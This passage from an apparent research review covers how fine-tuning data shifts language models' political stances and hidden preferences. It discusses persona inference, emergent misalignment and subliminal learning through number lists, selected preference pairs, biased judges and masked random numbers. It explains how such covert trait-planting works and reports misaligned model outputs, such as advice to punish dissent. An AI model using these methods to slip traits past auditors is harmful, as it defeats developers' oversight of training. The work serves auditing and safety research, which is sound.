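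When closeness to each party is measured separately, right-leaning economics brought the model closer to Republicans (from 0.662 to 0.703) and barely changed its closeness to Democrats. Left-leaning economics moved the model away from both parties, but the shift away from Republicans was larger. It would therefore be wrong to say that this model had "become more Democratic", although its partisan score rose.

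### A bare list of team names

All these files contain sentences, which can express an attitude. Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* comes closest to testing a bare list. Each training example for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct pairs the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with only a team name. One file lists 98 teams from coastal states and the other lists 99 from the American South. Terry expected the model to become more liberal when fine-tuned on the coastal file and more conservative when fine-tuned on the southern one.

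The nine test questions covered gay marriage, abortion, gun rights, immigration, the immigration enforcement agency ICE, welfare spending, climate change and the two main parties. Each was answered with a single digit from 0 to 9. On eight of the nine, the original model put over 95 per cent of its probability on one digit. Both trained copies spread their probability much more widely, and sometimes around a different centre. The original almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while both copies occasionally gave it a 1. The rating for ICE was consistently 5 before training and often 0 afterwards.

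But these changes didn't follow party lines, since both copies became more supportive of gun rights and both also supported abortion. Graham and colleagues cite the study as showing that team preferences shift political beliefs. The study does show that, but it doesn't show that the teams' regional politics carried over. Because the two copies resembled each other, the cause is more likely to be something the two files share than the particular teams they list.

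Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions. Qwen normally says it has no personal views, but every training example flatly states a preference. This would explain why the cautious 5 for ICE disappeared.

He also considers that the models may have lost some coherence. There is good evidence for this in answers that look more like damage than a new outlook. When he asked a southern copy that had given gay marriage a 1 to explain the rating, it sometimes defended the 1, sometimes said it should have been a 9, and sometimes called marriage equality "a basic human right". One of the coastal copy's explanations, on abortion, drifted into taco ingredients.

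The format may also contribute. The file pairs one question with about a hundred different answers, so the training loss is lowest when the model gives each name a probability of about 1 in 98. Training toward this even spread could also make its probabilities for the digits more even, whatever the subject. A file of favourite colours in the same format would test this, as would a file that mixed both lists of teams. Without such a control, the experiment shows that about a hundred names can disturb a model's stated positions, but not that the names implied any position.

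The result still suggests that averages can mislead an auditor. If support for both gun rights and abortion rises, a single left–right score might hardly move.

### Style without opinion

An informal experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite 848 passages from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets, while keeping their subject. GPT-4o-mini also rated the political lean of the rewritten passages. It rated almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

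The experimenter then trained copies of GPT-4.1 on the rewritten passages, on the originals, and on an equal mix of the two, and gave each copy the political compass test ten times. The test scores economic views and attitudes to authority separately. The copy trained on the Trump-style passages came out significantly more authoritarian, and the mix had a smaller effect in the same direction. A filter for opinions would not have flagged the Trump-style passages, though any human reader would have recognised his style.

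A serious objection is that GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the passages while imitating Trump, may have left statistical traces in them that readers can't see but another OpenAI model can absorb, as student models do in subliminal learning. Comparing them with the original passages doesn't rule this out, because Wallace wrote those. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the essay in another style would show whether its text has this effect in general, but not whether the instruction to imitate Trump left a trace. Settling this would require people or an unrelated model to write the Trump-style passages. If GPT-4.1 still became more authoritarian, the readable style would be enough to explain the shift.

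Graham and colleagues ran a similar test outside politics. They rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the voice of "a polished wellness publication" without changing the content. GPT-4.1's credulity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.49 on health questions and by 0.55 on architecture and design. The model also pushed back less against users with dangerous health beliefs, scoring 0.58 instead of 0.74. However, the credulity score also rose by 0.27 on hobby questions, where credulity about a topic like jigsaw puzzles has little clear meaning. Some of the apparent change in belief is probably just the wellness voice, which the judge scored as credulous.

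Judges can mistake a change in style for a change in values. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that models remained biased against answers containing swearing even when explicitly told to evaluate the content and ignore the tone. The compass test and the forced choices are less prone to this problem because their answers leave little room for style.

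### Neutral conversations with raters from four countries

If style alone can imply an outlook, ordinary human feedback might too. Two researchers tested this with PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rate models' answers. They excluded conversations about values or controversies and took about 600 preference pairs per country from raters in the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They used these pairs to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO.

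The American and British copies differed reliably on three of the 22 features of style compared. The American copy used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks. All three effects were small, with Cohen's d below 0.3, and about one of the 22 features should pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance. A classifier that tried to tell the copies apart by style was right 52.7 per cent of the time, give or take 9.6 points, which is no better than chance.

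Opinions did not clearly transfer. On survey questions with known answers from each country, the American and British copies matched their own country better than the others by about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The Chilean and Mexican copies matched their own countries worse, by 0.03 and 0.02. None of the four differences was distinguishable from zero.

This result tempers the more dramatic ones, but only modestly. The model has half a billion parameters and may have learned little about how Chilean opinion differs from British opinion. Each country's raters presumably disagreed with one another about politics, so their combined preferences may not have favored any particular political outlook, whereas the economics and music files were consistent throughout. The experiment does suggest that a few hundred everyday preferences from a mixed group of people won't necessarily give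 a small model their opinions.

### The inferred author

The leading explanation for these shifts starts with pretraining, when a language model has to learn how different kinds of people write, and what else they tend to say, in order to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that an AI assistant is one of the characters learned this way, which later training selects and refines. For any training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give this answer to this question. Training on the example then makes the assistant more like that character in every context.

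As an idealisation, this works like Bayes' rule. If a stands for a possible author and each example pairs a question xᵢ with an answer yᵢ, then

P(a | data) ∝ P(a) · Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, a)

Suppose that each of 200 economics answers is 1.05 times as likely to come from a free-market conservative as from the usual assistant. No reviewer would notice a difference that small. But if the answers are independent evidence, the ratios multiply, and the full set is about 17,000 times as likely to come from the conservative (1.05²⁰⁰). The true figure would be far smaller, because real answers overlap in their evidence and training may not weigh evidence this neatly. Still, a model that learned to answer as that conservative would also express the conservative's views on other topics, such as prisons.

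The best evidence for this account comes from data that is harmful or just odd. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed hostility to humans when discussing unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the hostility doesn't appear. The code is practically the same in both cases, but writing it on request suggests obedience rather than malice. In another case they cite, training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century author might.

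Researchers have also found signs of such characters inside models. In GPT-4o, one pattern of activations grows stronger after harmful fine-tuning. The same pattern also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and strengthening or weakening it changes how badly the model behaves.

Training on matters of taste can have a similar effect. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on harmless but unpopular preferences in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers to standard emergent misalignment questions 15.9 per cent of the time. Training on popular preferences in the same format produced notably fewer misaligned answers. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B. Claude wrote the training answers, and neither trained model is related to Claude, so a hidden signal between related models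 is an unlikely explanation.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did not test politics, but it measured how widely trained habits spread. The researchers trained 120 models in habits such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation). The closer the internal representation of the prompt used in training was to the model's default persona, the more widely the habit spread to other prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. In another experiment, they first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it flattery under that prompt. The gap in flattery between that prompt and others was 5.6, compared with 26.0 without the first step. A plain file of questions and answers, with no special system prompt, trains the default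 persona itself, so on this account any slant in the file should follow the model into most conversations.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how unsafe advice and flattery spread from one topic to another in five models. The relationship was close to

Φ⁻¹(p_other) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where p_trained and p_other are the shares of answers showing the trait on the trained topic and on another topic, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With an invented intercept of −0.3 and slope of 0.8, a model that shows the trait in half its answers on the trained topic would show it in 38 per cent elsewhere, and one at 80 per cent would reach 65. For any pair of topics, models of different makes fell on roughly the same line. That is what one would expect if training strengthened a single character. But ordinary classifiers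 show the same sort of line when their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data is compared, and nobody thinks they have characters, so the line fits the explanation without singling it out.

### Where the explanation struggles

The team names result is the hardest to explain. By the arithmetic above, 99 Southern teams should be overwhelming evidence of a Southern author. It may be that living in the South is only weak evidence of conservatism, or that the file fits no author at all because nobody has 99 favourite teams. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were offered after the result, and Terry had used the same reasoning to predict the opposite.

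The classical-music file raises the same difficulty. Graham and colleagues expected a rightward shift but got an average of −0.03, with answers moving right on personal relationships and left on the environment. They attribute this to the character, a snobbish professor who is not a typical right-winger. Such a person is easy to imagine, but a character chosen after the results are known can explain almost any result. They write in their slides for the study, "We don't really know the mechanism yet."

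A simpler explanation is that unusual training data of any kind loosens the restraint that earlier training instilled. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports emergent misalignment on the first attempt at training a model on crude but harmless answers. Loosened restraint would also explain why training on right-leaning economics made GPT-4.1 more extreme on both left-wing and right-wing prompts. But it can't explain why the left-leaning and right-leaning files, which had identical questions and the same tone, moved the model in opposite directions. Loosened restraint may well account for some of the extreme answers, and the content of the files for the direction of the shift.

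Training may instead shift a general left–right association without the model inferring an author. Other researchers have reported neurons that influence political answers across topics, which would fit this account. Graham and colleagues found further support when they asked their economics models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. Models with right-leaning training chose right, clockwise and starboard more often than models with left-leaning training did, while choices between east and west didn't change. An association between words explains this far better than an inferred author does, since conservatives have no known preference for starboard.

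However, a single left–right association would shift a model's answers on every political topic in the same direction, and the classical-music model shifted left on some topics and right on others. Such an association also doesn't easily explain the model trained on false food-safety advice, which endorsed both left-wing and right-wing claims as long as they challenged the mainstream. A cleaner test would use training data that never mentions religion or pay but whose apparent author holds an unusual mixture of views, such as a churchgoing trade unionist. If the model then moved left on wages and right on family life, the better explanation would be that it had inferred an author.

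## Number sequences and selected examples that carry a hidden preference

Models can acquire a preference from lists of three-digit numbers, as Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. If a model infers what kind of author wrote its training data, that could explain how prose about taxes changes its answers about prisons. It is a much weaker explanation for the number lists, because almost anyone could have written them.

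### From owls to numbers and back

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This prompted model was the teacher. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers, collected 30,000 replies and discarded any that were not correctly formatted lists of numbers, which removed between 23 and 38 per cent, depending on the teacher. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, drawn at random. Finally, they asked this student model for its favourite animal, wording the question in 50 different ways.

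For the control dataset, GPT-4.1 nano wrote the same quantity of numbers with no system prompt. The students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree far more often than the original model did. In an informal replication with GPT-4.1 nano, the probability of "owl" as a one-word answer rose from 66 to 93 per cent. Nief and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. In their best run with the model's default system prompt, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

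Cloud and colleagues also transferred preferences through computer code and through worked reasoning on maths problems. Numbers from a misaligned teacher made the student misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. But they could not transmit wealth-seeking. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured owls might also start to favour other birds.

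The effect disappeared when the teacher and student were unrelated. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference to Qwen2.5. The preference also failed to transfer between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, although all three split text into tokens the same way. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, without training on them, did not transfer it either. If the numbers themselves were associated with owls, other models should have picked up the preference too. An auditor therefore needs to know which model wrote a dataset. A company meets the condition for this kind of transfer if it fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on examples written by GPT-4.1, but not if it uses them to train Qwen.

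### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let L be the loss that gives the teacher its trait, such as the loss on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl". The teacher takes one small training step, so its weights become

θ_T = θ₀ + εa, with a = −∇L(θ₀)

where ε is a small number and a is the direction in which L falls fastest. Now pick any input, however unrelated to owls. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each of the model's outputs per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs on this input then differ from the original model's by about εJa.

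The student trains to close that gap. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of η, its first step moves its weights by

b = ηε · JᵀJa

The dot product of the teacher's direction a and the student's step b is a · b = ηε · |Ja|². A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. The student's step changes the loss L by about ∇L · b = −a · b, which is zero or less. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore strengthens the teacher's trait in the student or leaves it unchanged.

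A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose raising either weight by 1 adds 1 to the model's score for "owl", while the score for some number rises by 1 with the first weight and by 2 with the second. If a teacher's weights both increase by 0.1, its score rises by 0.2 for "owl" and 0.3 for the number. The student is trained only on the 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, its weights rise by 0.03 and 0.06, which adds 0.09 to its score for "owl". In an unrelated model, raising the second weight by 1 might instead lower the number's score by 2. The same training would then change the weights by 0.03 and −0.06, lowering the score for "owl" by 0.03.

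The assumptions are a long way from the experiment. The theorem covers one tiny step by each model, whereas the students took many. It has the student learn from the teacher's full output probabilities, while the real students saw only sampled text, and a filter had removed some of that. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but a system prompt changes no weights at all. (Cloud and colleagues got similar results with fine-tuned teachers, which fit better.)

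A critic also objected that the theorem allows the student's step to be almost perpendicular to the teacher's, in which case hardly any owl preference would transfer. One of the researchers replied that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone. The theorem explains why a shared starting point matters but not why the effect is so large. It applies more directly to another of their experiments, in which a small image classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher, without seeing a digit or the teacher's digit labels.

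### Many tiny correlations

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general account, in which nobody has to generate data. Ordinary examples already correlate slightly with many behaviours, and someone can add up these correlations by choosing the right examples.

The account rests on a regularity in the probabilities that language models give to whole answers. For a system prompt s, a question p and an answer r,

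log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

where φ(s) is a vector that depends only on the system prompt and ψ(p, r) is a vector that depends only on the question and answer. About 10,000 dimensions are enough for a good approximation. Earlier work found this pattern in a range of modern models, and found that it is absent before pretraining and develops during it.

The effect of an owl-loving system prompt is then a single direction, v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ stands for an empty prompt. For a preference pair with preferred answer r₊ and rejected answer r₋, the log-linear score is

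w = [log P(r₊ | p, s) − log P(r₋ | p, s)] − [log P(r₊ | p) − log P(r₋ | p)] ≈ v · [ψ(p, r₊) − ψ(p, r₋)]

Suppose a model assigns log-probabilities of −40.0 to the preferred answer and −42.0 to the other without the owl prompt, and −41.0 and −43.1 with it. The gap grows from 2.0 to 2.1, so w is 0.1. The owl prompt makes the model favour the preferred answer slightly more, even though the answers may be about an unrelated topic such as tax returns.

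Suppose that w follows a bell curve across a large dataset, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores of 10,000 random pairs add up to about 0, give or take 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. If we instead select the top 5 per cent of 200,000 pairs, we also get 10,000 pairs, but their total is about 2,060. This is because the top 5 per cent of a bell curve averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a score of 0.206. Even if we selected 10,000 pairs only for having a positive score, their total would be about 800.

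A reviewer couldn't notice this in any one pair, because at a score of 0.206 the owl prompt multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 1.23. The total score grows in proportion to the number of selected pairs, while the spread of a random total grows only with the square root of that number. Larger datasets therefore make the selection more effective without making any single pair more suspicious.

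The arithmetic also applies when nobody selects the pairs on purpose. If some habit of the annotators moved the mean score from 0 to 0.01, the scores of 10,000 unselected pairs would add up to about 100, ten times the random spread. But the experiments all used deliberate selection, so they don't show how often this happens by accident.

The account needs further assumptions to get from scores to a trained model. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Shetty, Syla and Li, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the same work, states them as a working hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(∅), the model's default position, and hardly changes the vectors for questions and answers. If so, training on pairs that lean towards v moves the default position towards v, and the model answers somewhat as if it had the owl prompt. According to an informal version of the theorem, if a model comes close to minimising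 the DPO loss on the selected pairs, its changes in preference correlate with those the system prompt would cause.

Subliminal learning is a special case. The teacher is the model with the owl prompt, so the numbers it generates are, on average, more probable with that prompt than without it. The average score per list is therefore small but positive, and the scores add up over 10,000 lists.

### What the selected pairs taught

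In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026) describes how the team tested this on Tulu 2.5, a standard collection of preference pairs for training helpful assistants. They scored every pair with one model, OLMo2-7B-Instruct, and kept the top-scoring tenth. They then removed examples directly related to the target behaviour and trained several models on the remaining pairs, with no system prompt.

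In the animal test, the team removed every example that mentioned the target animal, then asked each trained model ten general-knowledge questions 100 times each and counted the answers that mentioned the animal. One model, giving advice on household budgets, warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill. A second test tried to change the language of the answers. The team kept only English examples, chosen for their alignment with an instruction to reply in another language, and a model trained on one such selection replied in Spanish. In a third test, the system prompt described a ruler who wanted to subjugate humanity, and an LLM judge counted the misaligned answers. One model recommended punishing dissent harshly and rewriting public narratives.

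These effects carried over to models other than the one that scored the pairs, including models with different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed this with pairs selected for sycophancy and for misalignment. Every student it tested showed more of the target trait than before training, and more than after training on a random subset of the same data. (The same work also reconstructs instructions that would explain the data, which is useful for forecasting.)

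This differs from the number lists, and it weakens the claim that the selected pairs have no readable connection to the trait. If unrelated models respond to the same pairs in the same way, they are probably responding to something they all learned from human text. For example, removing every mention of elephants doesn't remove a preference for vivid comparisons, and pairs chosen for the despotic ruler might favour a commanding tone. Someone might see such a pattern by comparing thousands of selected and unselected pairs.

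Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on plain example answers than on preference pairs. Example answers are often less varied, and they all push the model towards some other behaviour, such as sounding like a helpful assistant. Both answers in a preference pair usually push it that way too, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of this shared effect.

### A judge that only picks the winner

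If selection is enough, a biased judge could pass on a preference without writing any of the training text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The neutral copy wrote five number lists for each prompt. The other copy, used as the judge, scored each list by how much more likely it became under a system prompt about loving an animal. The list with the largest increase was labeled the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest was labeled the rejected answer. In effect, this is the log-linear score applied to numbers.

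They then trained one model on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and asked both to choose a favourite from five animals. For models trained with DPO, the table gives the percentage of questions on which the model trained on the original labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the other model did. With no transfer, this should be about 50%.

| How the judge chose | Cat | Lion | Panda |
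|---|---|---|---|
| By comparing probabilities | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| By writing its choice, with only a system prompt for bias | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| By writing its choice, after biased training and with the system prompt | 2% | 84% | 62% |

The first row shows strong transfer for cats and lions and none for pandas. Both models trained on identical text, so only the order of the labels can account for the difference. The label carries one bit of information per pair, as Magistrali and colleagues say, but the judge also chose which two of the five lists to use. Together, the choice of lists and their order select one of 20 ordered pairs, which can carry up to 4.3 bits.

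Most companies use a judge that reads two answers and writes down which is better, as in the other two rows. The results in those rows are erratic, and Magistrali and colleagues call them preliminary. For cats, the preference moved in the wrong direction. For now, the danger is clearest when the judge's operator can access its probabilities and uses them to select the pairs.

### Entangled tokens, divergence tokens and a steering vector

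Researchers have proposed several explanations for how number lists carry a preference. Zur and colleagues suggested that the cause is entangled tokens. A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions, so it can't give each token an independent direction, and raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087". The teacher model that prefers owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and training a student model on "087" would make "owl" more likely.

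Part of the effect could be a tendency to produce a particular word more than a preference for the animal. In the informal replication with GPT-4.1 nano, the student also named "owl" as its least favourite animal about 1 per cent of the time, and picked it about 1.5 per cent of the time when asked for any three-letter word. "Owl" was not among the original model's 20 most likely answers to either question. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, object that a student trained to prefer cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. They also cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues that left entangled tokens out of the training data and still found transfer. Qwen2.5 is another difficult case for the entangled-token explanation, because it reads numbers one digit at a time and so has no single token for 087 that could be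 entangled with anything.

Schrodi and colleagues instead located the signal in divergence tokens, the occasional positions where teachers with different favourite animals would predict different next tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, leaving these tokens out of training removed the effect. This is good evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain why learning a few digits would change a model's favourite animal.

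Blank and colleagues have the most complete answer. A steering vector is a direction that someone can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They measured the average change in activations that the system prompt causes in the teacher,

v_teacher = mean of [ h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

where h stands for the activations and x is a number prompt. They defined v_student in the same way, as the average change that fine-tuning causes in the student. During training, the student's vector turned steadily towards the teacher's. A student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher stayed at a cosine of about 0.1.

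They then tested whether the vectors cause the transfer. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations but kept the system prompt, the teacher's numbers transferred almost none of the preference. When they added v_teacher without a system prompt, the numbers transferred the preference. In the student, cancelling the change along v_student removed more than half of the new preference, and adding v_student to the original model produced some of the preference without any training.

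On this account, adding the cat vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes everything else it writes, including numbers, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats from the data but leaves these other changes. The student can reproduce them by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

This explains why transfer fails across models, since a different model would need a different vector to produce the same disturbance. It also explains why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the more adding an animal's vector changed the model's answers, the better the preference transferred (correlation 0.75). Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and subliminal learning didn't transfer those preferences either. In related experiments, students learned even random vectors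 from a steered teacher, but gained no recognisable trait.

Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete. In Qwen, the vector does not reproduce the full preference for cats. They also cannot firmly explain why the training method matters so much. The effect appeared with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates according to the size of its recent gradients, but not with plain gradient descent. They found that without the rescaling, a few weights with very large gradients obscure the signal. Blank and colleagues mention other researchers who did get the effect with plain gradient descent, but could not reproduce that result themselves.

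*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem, in which the student must recover the teacher's vector from data that contain only a weak signal of it. In its experiments, correcting each update for how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in different directions brought the recovered vector much closer to the teacher's. That would fit with the importance of Adam's rescaling and with the tens of thousands of examples that most demonstrations use.

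The divergence-token and steering-vector accounts are compatible, since the first describes where the signal is in the data and the second describes what the student learns from it. The log-linear account is similar to the steering account but uses the probabilities of answers instead of activations. These two accounts differ most in how they treat unrelated models. The log-linear account assumes that models share roughly the same vectors for questions and answers, which fits the results for selected preference pairs but not those for number lists. Those vectors are probably much more similar across models for ordinary prose than for random digits, which would explain the difference.

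### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning peaked at an intermediate LoRA rank and vanished with full fine-tuning, and concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. If this held generally, an auditor could ignore subliminal learning whenever a developer had trained all the weights.

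Later experiments on the same Qwen model challenge this conclusion. The earlier comparison had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. With the best learning rate for each rank, the peak disappeared, and models trained at low ranks acquired the preference from 10,000 examples. Models trained at rank 256, the highest tested, or with full fine-tuning still showed no preference with that amount of data. With 250,000 examples, models acquired the preference at every rank, and full fine-tuning came close as its data approached a million examples. New examples mattered more than extra training, since 40 passes through the same 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes through about 26,000 different ones.

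These results show that the transfer is not just an artefact of LoRA, because it also occurs when all the weights are trained. However, Nief and colleagues' practical observation still holds for a small file of numbers, where full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples transferred nothing at any learning rate.

That reassurance may not apply to preference pairs. In the same experiments, the researchers trained a small OLMo model with DPO on pairs selected by the log-linear score, and transfer became stronger as the rank increased. They measured transfer by how often the target animal appeared in stories and everyday answers. The trend did not hold when they asked for a favourite animal in one word. They have no explanation for the reversal.

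The second part of Nief and colleagues' argument, that the effect is fragile, has held up better. Their model named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time when it had Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing. With no system prompt in the test, the same model named wolves 12.9 per cent of the time, not much above the original 8.9. When they trained and tested another copy with a prompt calling it ChatGPT, the rate reached 97.9 per cent. Switching off the LoRA matrices at the single word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. An auditor who tests with a different system prompt from the one used in training could easily miss this kind of preference.

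Fragility may also explain some disagreements between laboratories. For example, Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did.

### Random numbers without a teacher

Until recently, a model with the target preference, such as a favourite animal, had always written or selected the data. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no such model. They took about 20,000 prompts asking for a list of numbers and filled in the replies with a random number generator.

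Instead of changing the data, they left some numbers out of the training loss. The model still reads these numbers, but training does not adjust its weights to predict them. In terms of the usual loss, they minimised

−Σ mₜ · log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a masked number and 1 for the rest. To choose what to mask, they first trained a model on all the numbers. From its gradients, they estimated how far training on each number would push the model towards answering "elephant" instead of another animal. They then started again from the original model and masked the 27 per cent of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants.

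The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, named the elephant as its favourite animal 17 per cent of the time before the masked training and 80 per cent of the time after it. Masking the numbers that pushed the model most strongly towards elephants reduced the rate to about zero, while masking random numbers left it close to the original 17 per cent. The masked training also raised the rate for cats from 2 to 54 per cent and for wolves from 4 to 45 per cent. It had little effect for animals the model rarely named, such as snakes, and almost none for polar bears.

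Masking only 10 per cent of the numbers raised the elephant rate to 50 per cent. When Long and Paulo masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the rate rose steadily from one end of the ranking to the other. The signal was therefore not confined to a few special tokens, which favours the idea that it comes from many tiny correlations over the idea that it comes entirely from a few divergence tokens.

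The result comes from a preliminary note on small effects of individual numbers, and Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works. It also requires precise knowledge of the model, because the most useful numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model that differed only in random seed or training data order. Rankings computed from the original model, before it had trained on the random numbers, raised the elephant rate only to between 25 and 28 per cent. It would be hard to select such numbers by accident or without access to the model's gradients.

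The preference comes from the list of masked positions, which may exist only in the training code. The numbers themselves are random and would pass any test for randomness, so an auditor needs to check which tokens counted towards the loss.

### From animals to politics

Almost all of this evidence concerns animals. The table lists what each group managed to transfer.

| Work | What carried the trait | Traits transferred |
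|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Numbers, code, maths reasoning | Favourite animals and trees, misalignment |
| Nief and colleagues | Numbers | Favourite animals; less consistently, trees and bands |
| Blank and colleagues | Numbers, code, paraphrases | Favourite animals; from steered teachers, styles such as pirate speech |
| Magistrali and colleagues | Preference labels on numbers | Cats and lions |
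| Aden-Ali and colleagues | Selected preference pairs | Animals, language of reply, a despotic persona |
| *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* | Selected preference pairs | Sycophancy, misalignment |
| Long and Paulo | Masked random numbers | Favourite animals |

None of these experiments measured a change in a position on taxes, abortion or immigration. Misalignment and the despotic persona come closest to a moral stance, but they are extreme, so we can learn little about a modest change of view by testing for them. The closest political result is in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, which used normal-looking text instead of numbers to transfer positive sentiment towards figures such as Ronald Reagan and Stalin.

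Researchers often test for a favourite animal because it is easy to measure. The answer is one word, and the original model rarely names most animals, so a change stands out. But relying on one-word answers makes the evidence harder to extend to politics. A model that has only become more likely to say "owl" can seem to prefer owls, but saying "taxes" more often would not make it favour higher or lower taxes. A political stance also has to hold across many questions, some where it calls for a yes and others where it calls for a no.

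There is also reason to expect political outlooks to transfer. According to Blank and colleagues, a trait transfers if adding its vector to the model's activations changes the model's answers. The economics files suggested that models have a general association between left-wing and right-wing positions, so a political outlook may well have a stronger vector than a preference for raccoons.

An experimenter could test this directly by having three teachers continue the same lists of numbers, one with a libertarian system prompt, one with a socialist prompt, and a neutral one as the control. Students trained on each set would then answer the same forced-choice political questions. Before training the students, the experimenter could add each outlook's vector to the original model and check whether its answers change. If they don't, Blank and colleagues' results imply that training on the numbers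 won't change them either.

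## How to measure a model's stances and tell a shift from noise

The result of such an experiment would depend heavily on the wording of the political questions and the form of the answers. An auditor has to choose both before any fine-tuning, because the same test must be used on the starting model and the trained one. The usual options are questionnaires with fixed answers, open questions scored by an LLM judge, paired requests from opposite political sides, and everyday tasks such as drafting or summarising. Fine-tuning can change a model's results on one of these tests without changing them on another.

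### Questionnaires and open questions

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz designed for people. It has 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", each with four possible answers from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The website converts the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10, using an unpublished formula. An auditor can't work out from the scores how much one changed answer contributed, so they should keep all 62 answers.

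Fixed-choice answers are easy to collect and need no interpretation. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 260 million of them from seven open models, which would have been impractical with free text. They had the models play 200,000 invented people, then added explicit political labels to the descriptions. A right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, but a left-wing libertarian label moved the economic scores of three of the four smallest models to the right.

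Small models may play that role badly, or the test may register it badly. Either way, a small shift in such a model's economic score would mean very little. An auditor can check for this problem before training by prompting the starting model to answer as a socialist and then as a libertarian, and seeing whether the scores differ in the expected direction.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to agree with statements in general. If most of the test statements are left-wing, this looks like a shift to the left. Pairing each statement with its opposite fixes the problem, because the extra agreement with both cancels out.

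Multiple-choice answers reveal little about what most users see. As OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* points out, most people don't ask ChatGPT to choose an option on a compass test. Bernardelle and colleagues cite work in which forced choices and free text gave different results for the same model. Open questions are closer to ordinary use and show which considerations a model raises, but someone has to score the answers. An LLM judge may be biased, or may score a change of style as a change of position.

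Human raters are a useful check on the judge. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Such ratings depend partly on the raters' own politics, so an auditor needs raters from both sides.

With either format, the auditor should report results by topic, because opposite shifts on different topics can cancel out in an average. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results this way instead of sorting models into preset ideological types.

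### Paired requests and everyday tasks

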